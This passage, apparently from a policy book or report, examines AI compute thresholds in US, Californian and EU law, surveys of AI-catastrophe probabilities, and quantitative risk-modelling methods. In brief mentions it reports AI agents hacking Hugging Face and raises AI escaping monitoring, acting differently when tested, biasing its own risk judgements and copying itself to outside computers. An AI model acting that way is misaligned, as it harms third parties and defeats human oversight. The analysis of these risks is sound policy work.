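where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If every parameter works on every token, a model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10^26 FLOP. The company picks both numbers before it starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use.

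A legal threshold on this total is based on the assumptions that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. Larger training runs usually produce better test results, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities. It is less certain that more capable models are more dangerous, because the danger depends on who uses the model and for what.

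Compute is also a proxy for spending on training. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, both rough but realistic figures, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A threshold at that level leaves out universities and most start-ups, which presumably made it easier for politicians to accept.

### From the White House to Sacramento

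President Biden's executive order on AI introduced a threshold of 10^26 training operations to American policy in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to work out which models companies should report, and to use 10^26 in the meantime. It gave no reason for the number. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was above every known model and would apply only to the next generation.

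President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting rule before any publicly known model would have met it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that February.

The Biden administration had used the number again in its last days, in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule exempted models that anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones, so the effective threshold would have risen as downloadable models improved.

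In California, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom then convened a group of experts. According to the July 2025 press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener used their recommendations in his next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, with the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

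SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it sets no specific safety standards and only requires developers to explain how, if at all, they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Supporters defended the threshold of 10^26 operations on the grounds that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars doing it, according to a California Legislature analysis. That is good reason to think these companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't show that a model becomes dangerous at the threshold.

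In December 2023, European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. The European Commission said this covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

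| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Duty above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security and safety tests to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | Get a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries | Abandoned in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying |
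| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force, with these duties applying since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each such model; with revenue above $500 million, also a plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |

### The argument over a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that regulators need to know which models to look at before release, and nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A company can calculate compute in advance, an auditor can check it against records of chip use, and a developer can't easily avoid the threshold without building a weaker model. Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter. A regulator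 should examine any model above the threshold more closely and use the findings to decide which safeguards it needs.

The same year, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known case against compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama was trained on more text, but by the formula above it still used only about a fifth as much compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, and neither adds to its training compute. Some biology models could help somebody make a pathogen despite being small. Hooker thought governments had a poor record of predicting technology, and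 recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler already accepted that compute is a poor measure of risk. It can still work as a filter as long as new and dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown had argued in 2023 that this would usually be so, because a more efficient training method lets small developers catch up with last year's leaders but also lets the leaders go further. Regulators then have time to study what a large model can do before a smaller one matches it.

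That reply answers the Falcon example but not the biology models, which may be dangerous even if no larger model came before them. The executive order's lower threshold for biological data was an attempt to deal with them. The reply also depends on the leading companies continuing to use much more compute than everyone else, and on the threshold lying between the two groups. A regulator has to keep moving the threshold to keep it between them.

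### What efficiency does to a fixed number

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that developers were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

10^26 / 6^*t*

FLOP after *t* years. The table also gives the result if efficiency improves only half as fast:

| Years later | Compute for the same ability, 3 times a year | Compute for the same ability, 6 times a year |
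|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, after two years of progress, matching a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would require computing power well below the EU's threshold too. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, but progress at this rate would offset that difference in only about 15 months. A company that stays just under 10^26 FLOP could, after two years, build a model that would earlier have taken 3.6 × 10^27.

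Benchmarks may make small models look better than they are, because a small model can match an older, larger one on tests and still know less. But whatever the exact rate of improvement, the most capable model a company can build without crossing the threshold gets better every year unless legislators lower the threshold.

### Counting models above the threshold

Before Kaplan's disclosure, most published forecasts concerned the opposite problem, that too many models would cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that by April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. They and Epoch AI projected how fast those numbers would grow.

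| Projection | Threshold | Date | Central count | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Epoch AI assumed that each year the compute in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold and the number of notable models by 18%. It then drew models at random from the historical spread of sizes and counted those above each threshold. Its ranges come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario about investment. The first versions of its central and optimistic scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030, so the researchers assumed less investment.

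Kumar and Manning took the total compute the world would use for AI and divided it among models of different sizes. They used two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the lower one three times the weight of the other, a choice they describe as subjective. Their ranges are 90% intervals. The two projections broadly agree, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

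Both counts differ from the number of models that regulators would have to supervise, because a Chinese model available only in China isn't subject to EU or Californian law, and Epoch AI counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. But the growth would be hard for any regulator to handle. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which catches every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. In their median forecasts, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

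### Claude below 10^26

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a newly trained model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss figures and stated that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He attributed this to fast progress in training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and considered compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

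A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reported a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training. California's law also counts those stages, so the statement can be compared directly with the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models as a hobby, pointed out in reply that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the statement said "most".

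According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but it has to publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially changed model that is itself above that threshold. If Anthropic's largest model crossed it, the law covers the company, but Anthropic could still release most of the year's other Claude models without a report. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway. Another company with equally efficient methods might not, and if all its models were below the threshold, the law wouldn't apply to it.

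Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. At that rate, the $140 million training run in the earlier example would take about a third of one per cent of a year's spending. Most of the rest evidently went on things like running models for customers and doing experiments. The proposed caps on the share of compute used for research would cover those experiments, unlike a threshold on single training runs.

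Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one family of Claude models and revised his guess after the disclosure. Training compute is hard to estimate partly because outsiders work from the number of chips, and a chip does several times as many operations a second when it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Others can therefore verify compute, as Heim and Koessler claim, only if the company opens its records. Projections of how many models will cross a threshold have a similar weakness, because companies rarely publish their training compute and researchers have to estimate it.

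backslashN drew a worrying conclusion for international agreements. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* relies on governments monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit the research that companies publish. If strong models need less compute than people thought, a secret project could be smaller and harder to find. Nesov answered that the most dangerous abilities may still need a lot. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient, so matching it today would still take about 10^26. On those guesses a monitored threshold could still work, but it would have to be lower.

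Pachocki's alternative also has problems. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own dangers. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, measure how well they escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors, and have independent evaluators check the results.

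### Why legislators keep the number

In October 2023, 10^26 operations was more computing power than anybody had used to train a model. That made it a sensible threshold for choosing which models to watch, but it depended on the date, and legislators copied the number without that condition. The councillors' summary in the landfill example left out a condition in a similar way. The EU's Act is better in one respect, because it says that the threshold should change as training becomes more efficient.

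An old threshold also stays in force if officials do nothing. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027, but the old definition would have applied until the agency acted, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition by regulation. Legislators removed that power in response to opponents, and the Department of Technology now sends them recommendations once a year. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and only a new law can put them into effect. In its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected the reviews to deal mainly with too many models crossing the threshold.

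The rules for the review also favour compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what officials must consider, including whether a developer can tell early that the law covers it, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of dangerous abilities can't give early notice, since there is nothing to test until training is under way, and it is rarely simple. A compute threshold is simple and gives early notice. An official who follows the list could easily conclude that the 10^26 threshold should be lowered, but would have trouble replacing compute altogether.

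Other states' laws make it harder for one state to change its compute threshold alone. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* asks states to keep their definitions aligned so that developers don't face a dozen different sets of rules. It contrasts California's approach with a Michigan bill that ignores compute and covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. That spending test would have covered Anthropic regardless of its training compute, though falling costs would gradually weaken it too.

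Events have put pressure on California to tighten its law, but mainly for reasons other than compute. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake. State officials said the attack didn't meet the threshold for mandatory incident reports. That threshold depends on the harm done and not on FLOP, so a lower compute threshold would not have changed the outcome.

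In November the governor's office published recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies and a power to limit recursive self-improvement (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt them, fewer duties will depend on the 10^26 threshold, and the state may never have to decide what the right threshold is.

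## Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for danger because companies can count it in advance. Some researchers have tried to estimate the danger directly, as the probability that AI will kill much of humanity or permanently take control from humans. Most of the percentages that reach politicians come from asking people what they think. More recently, a few groups have tried to calculate the risk of particular disasters step by step, as engineers do for nuclear reactor accidents.

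### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists three versions of a question about extinction, and each researcher answered one, chosen at random.

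| Possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI in general. The forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1982 made the same mistake.

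*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A journalist could accurately quote either 5% or 16%, depending on which average they used.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger wording effect in 2023. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than the other group's. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that few people who answered 5% meant one in a million. But the finding suggests that people who rarely think about tiny probabilities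 are influenced by the scale they are given.

Only 15% of the researchers responded, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. However, Grace's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they can't rule it out with so low a response rate. A self-selected audience can answer very differently. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a nearly identical question was about 50%.

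Grace also concedes that the respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind, since the question included "disempowerment" and some people wrote in about other harms. The headline "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what the survey found. She defends the results mainly as evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, and recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

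### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that argument would narrow such differences. Between June and October 2022 it brought together 169 people for a "persuasion tournament" on the risks facing humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

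*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%. The specialists' medians were 20% and 6%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. People who gave high odds for AI also tended to give high odds for biological disasters and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably reflected a general outlook on disaster rather than knowledge of AI.

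Their track records don't settle the matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate. More questions will resolve in 2030. But most participants gave very low odds of an existential disaster before then, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains, so reaching 2030 without one would be consistent with nearly everyone's forecast.

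The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the researchers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from about 170 to about 30, so part of the original disagreement may have been about whether civilisation would recover.

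### What counts as a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the panel's answers from May and June 2026 to give the experts' odds that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The odds depend on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

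| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures depend on how fast AI progresses, so an official who wants a single number must also judge how likely rapid progress is. If she gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4%. If she thinks rapid progress is almost certain, it is close to 10%.

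Estimates for a smaller disaster were much higher. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical about extinction, gave the highest figure. They appear to expect AI to do serious harm but think it unlikely that the harm will reach most of humanity.

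A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, published the same June, used a looser definition of catastrophe and produced more alarming results. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the 272 experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Either the experts think a catastrophe is close to certain within five years, or they expect the same events to cause several of the risks at once.

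All these results appeared in 2026 and include the word "catastrophic" or a similar term. If one adviser tells a minister "1%" and another says "more than 10%", they may be answering different questions, though she might think they disagree. She would also need estimates of AI's possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the same panel considers gains from rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

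### From Hinton to the Senate

The best-known percentage is the personal judgement of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He has put the odds that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. Kashmir Reader reports that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont quoted the figure on X when he was promoting a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. The bill opens by citing warnings from Hinton, from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and from the heads of AI companies.

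In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a second bill, which would ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions are based on what a system can do and don't mention a probability. In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders called AI a product that leading experts warn "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

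In earlier cases, such as the 510,000 deaths in Report 9, readers remembered the number but forgot its conditions. Here, the sentence that people quoted left out the number. "Could potentially" is a weaker claim than 10% to 20% and easier to defend, but it doesn't help Congress compare this danger with others. Hinton's figure isn't much more useful as Sanders passed it on, because he gave no date by which the disaster would happen and didn't explain how Hinton reached the figure.

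Little evidence suggests that the percentage changed Sanders's mind. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also fears for jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being, so he would probably want restrictions on AI even without the percentage. He conceded in the speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument works about as well at 2% as at 20%, so his use of the figure was symbolic.

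### Building a number from steps

A percentage for the whole century doesn't much help an official decide whether a particular AI model is too dangerous to release. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has developed a method for calculating narrower risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method and tests it on cyberattacks. The researchers hope regulators will eventually be able to set limits on risk, like the American aviation rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

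The modellers listed attackers, targets and kinds of attack, which gave 560 combinations, and kept a few that seemed to have been common in the past or that AI might make much worse. They then broke each attack into parts and used past incidents to estimate what the risk would be without AI. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three.

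Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten criminal groups each attack five hospitals a year to lock up their records, which makes 50 attempts. An attack has four steps:

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a password | 20% | 30% |
| Move through the network unnoticed | 50% | 75% |
| Lock the patient records | 40% | 60% |
| Destroy the backups | 50% | 75% |
| All four | 2% | about 10% |

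If each successful attack costs $40 million, the expected damage without AI is 50 × 0.02 × $40 million, or $40 million a year. In the second column, AI makes each step one and a half times as likely to succeed, which raises the expected damage about fivefold, to roughly $200 million. Doubling only the chance of stealing a password would raise it to $80 million, so a modest improvement at every step can matter more than a large improvement at one.

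Nobody knows the numbers in the last column, so the modellers estimate them from test results. They take a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI, and rank its tasks by difficulty. For about five levels of difficulty, they ask experts how likely a criminal group, for example, would be to complete this step using an AI that can solve tasks up to that level but none harder. When a new AI model appears, they can use its benchmark score to look up the estimated risk.

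The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. For each quantity they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of crime. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using a language model in place of the experts. They told it to play five cybersecurity specialists, such as a "Red Team Operator" who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaged its five answers.

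The simulated experts passed several consistency checks. They gave higher risk estimates for harder tasks, and when Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks that measure the same ability, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks don't establish that the estimates were accurate. The language model agreed closely with only one of the two groups of human experts used for comparison.

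### How the uncertainty grows

Finally, the modellers combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, the same method of repeated random draws that produced the dates in the *AI 2027* timing models. This gives a range of possible damage instead of one figure.

The range can be very wide. In the example of hospital attacks without AI, the estimated damage is $40 million. If the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost could each be five times too high or too low, the true damage could be anywhere from $0.32 million, if all three are too high ($40 million divided by 125), to $5 billion, if all three are too low ($40 million multiplied by 125).

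It is unlikely that all three errors point the same way by chance. Suppose that each quantity follows a lognormal distribution, that the factor of five marks its 90% range, and that the errors are independent. The logarithms add, so the uncertainty in the total is a factor of

5^√3 ≈ 16

and the 90% range runs from about $2.5 million to $650 million. The average across simulations is about $170 million, more than four times the central estimate, because an error upwards adds more dollars than an equal error downwards removes. A report that gave only "$40 million" would leave out this difference as well as the range.

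That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the factor becomes 5^√(3 + 6ρ).

| Correlation between the errors | 90% range of yearly damage |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2.5 million to $650 million |
| 0.5 | $0.8 million to $2.1 billion |
| 1 | $0.32 million to $5 billion |

Some correlation between the estimates is likely. If attacks succeed more often than the modellers think, for example, more criminals will attempt them. Murray and colleagues say they don't model this link. They also expect to underestimate the total risk where rare attacks do enormous damage, because their experts estimate the damage from an average attack, not how much the damage varies.

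Even a correct model would be hard to check against one year's results. With 50 attempts in a year and a 2% success rate, there is a 36% chance of no successful attacks and an 8% chance of three or more.

### Disasters nobody has listed

A model built from known attacks leaves out those nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main weakness of AI risk analysis, and they propose combining the two methods that *AI 2027* and SaferAI use separately. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophe, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two groups would repeat the exercise regularly.

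American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them to estimate their likely losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the wind and the spread of the contamination. Nothing like this had happened, but the insurers could make an estimate because the scenario was so detailed.

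Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. A vivid story can seem more probable than it is, and independence would help because someone with no stake in the story would have to price it. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that the process can restrain pessimism by forcing people to assign low odds to frightening but implausible events. But the underwriters would have no claims history. For a radioactive bomb, they at least know what the buildings in the area are worth, whereas an AI that escapes human control might do damage of a kind they've never priced.

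### A laboratory test of one input

Some inputs to risk models can be measured. Anyone modelling how a novice might make a biological weapon, for example, has to estimate how much AI improves the novice's chances in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. A modeller who had assumed that AI tripled a novice's chances would have good reason to lower that figure.

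She would have no good reason to set it to zero, because a trial of this size can miss a real effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of unaided beginners complete the work and that AI doubles their chances to 12%. With about 76 people in each group, about five would succeed without AI and nine with it, and a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in four. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

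Murray and colleagues also point out that trials of this kind apply to particular AI models and quickly go out of date. They prefer benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. Benchmarks are a reasonable way to keep estimates current, but only trials test whether the scores mean what the experts think they mean. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before future trials of how much AI helps hackers, which would let outsiders see how accurate the predictions were.

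### Whether to use the numbers at all

In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as when an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident, or from a well-tested theory of how something happens. Neither is available for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Judgement can be trustworthy if the forecaster has a record of success on similar questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. In their view, a precise percentage makes a guess look like a measurement, and governments should not restrict people based on it.

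The survey and tournament evidence mostly supports critics who doubt the probability estimates. Changing the wording of a question or the group being asked can change the estimate tenfold, and tournament participants' estimates still differed by a similar factor or more after months of debate.

Grace replies that governments have to guess in any case. A government that decides to regulate AI, or not to, is acting on a guess about how dangerous it is, and she would rather have many informed people's guesses than the "unacknowledged guesses" of whoever makes the decision. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Officials who decline to estimate a risk from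 AI therefore in effect treat it as less likely than that. Yet even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 65,000 a year, which is above the likelihood threshold, though the two-year rule might still exclude it.

The disagreement matters less for some decisions than for others. Suppose a government would pay $100 trillion to avoid a catastrophe that was sure to happen, and is considering a policy that removes a tenth of the risk.

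| Probability of catastrophe | Most the policy is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | $12 billion |
| 20% (concerned group) | $2 trillion |

Both groups should support a safety inspectorate that achieves this for $1 billion, but only the concerned group should support a pause in AI development that costs $500 billion. An official can therefore act on the first proposal without deciding which group is right, but not on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the "tenth" is another guess, and that the calculation will justify any cost if the imagined loss is large enough.

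Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to plan without probabilities. They collect a wide range of scenarios and ask which government powers and skills would be useful in many of them. For example, a government could ask who would notice if an AI copied itself to rented computers, and who could legally order those computers to be shut down. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register for years, and the preparations for it didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. A plan that suited several kinds of pandemic might have worked better.

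Their own test of the method was small, covering 13 of 65 government capabilities with at most two ratings each. The method also still relies on some numbers. They chose to count every scenario equally, which gives an AI-assisted power grab the same weight as a cyberattack. But critics can see these weights, change them and check whether the ranking changes, and in the test most ways of ranking gave a similar order.

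### What the risk modellers cannot yet do

The people who build AI risk models openly acknowledge how much they still lack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where twenty-two experts discussed the problems. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the experts agreed on no single method that would meet that description.

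The data are poor. Benchmarks measure what an AI can do, not how often people will use it for harm, and an AI may behave differently when it recognises a test. Records of cyberattacks rarely include whether AI was involved. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to establish how much damage they would have done without it, which is the baseline for SaferAI's method.

Most models treat their parameters as independent, as in the narrowest row of the hospital table. Workshop participants thought this was rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might be related, and somebody would have to estimate each relationship. Some participants preferred simpler models, because extra detail built on weak data can make a result look more precise without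 making it more accurate.

No one can list all the ways AI might cause harm, so a risk estimate built from selected scenarios is probably too low. Such an estimate can still show that an AI system is too dangerous if it exceeds the limit on acceptable risk, but it can't show that a system is safe.

Using simulated experts is circular, because the modellers are asking a language model to judge the danger of language models. A more capable model might recognise how its answers will be used and bias them. Five characters played by one model also share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Policymakers may distrust simulated experts even if their judgements turn out to be accurate.

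Flood modellers can compare their predictions with a long record of floods. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to prevent the events that would create one. The participants suggested testing parts of a model with laboratory trials and running sensitivity analyses. They also favoured comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks but the same answer about which defence would reduce it most.

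That comparison requires people outside the AI companies to build some of the models. Several participants wanted developers to produce a basic risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it, and they objected to one organisation advising a company and later auditing it. But developers hold much of the evidence an evaluator would need, and they may withhold a dangerous scenario if publishing it could expose them to a lawsuit.

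## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The landfill engineer worked for the council that needed her answer. In four of the seven cases, the modellers had no client in government.

| Case | Who built it | Who asked for it | Decision in view | Evidence of influence | Condition lost on the way to the public | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | A team at MIT | The Club of Rome | Whether to stop growth | Mansholt's letter, but no decision | People's values don't greatly change | Sussex researchers reran the model |
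| Report 9 | Imperial College London | The government's scientific advisers | Whether to slow the epidemic or suppress it | Emails and minutes from the time; it may have brought the lockdown forward | Nobody acts or changes their behaviour | Outsiders tested the code and compared projections with deaths |
| Climate scenarios | Climate and energy modellers | The IPCC | How far to cut emissions and what warming to prepare for | Planners built on RCP8.5; the Paris goals relied on the lowest pathway | No climate policy and far more coal | Other researchers compared RCP8.5 with energy data |
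| *AI 2027* | The AI Futures Project | Nobody | None in particular | Vance read it; an adviser complained about the date | 2027 was the most likely year, not the median | A physicist read the code |
| Delay estimates | The AI Futures Project and others | Nobody | Waiting periods and compute caps | None by early December 2026 | Companies obey the rule (few of the public have seen the figures yet) | METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress contradicted the model |
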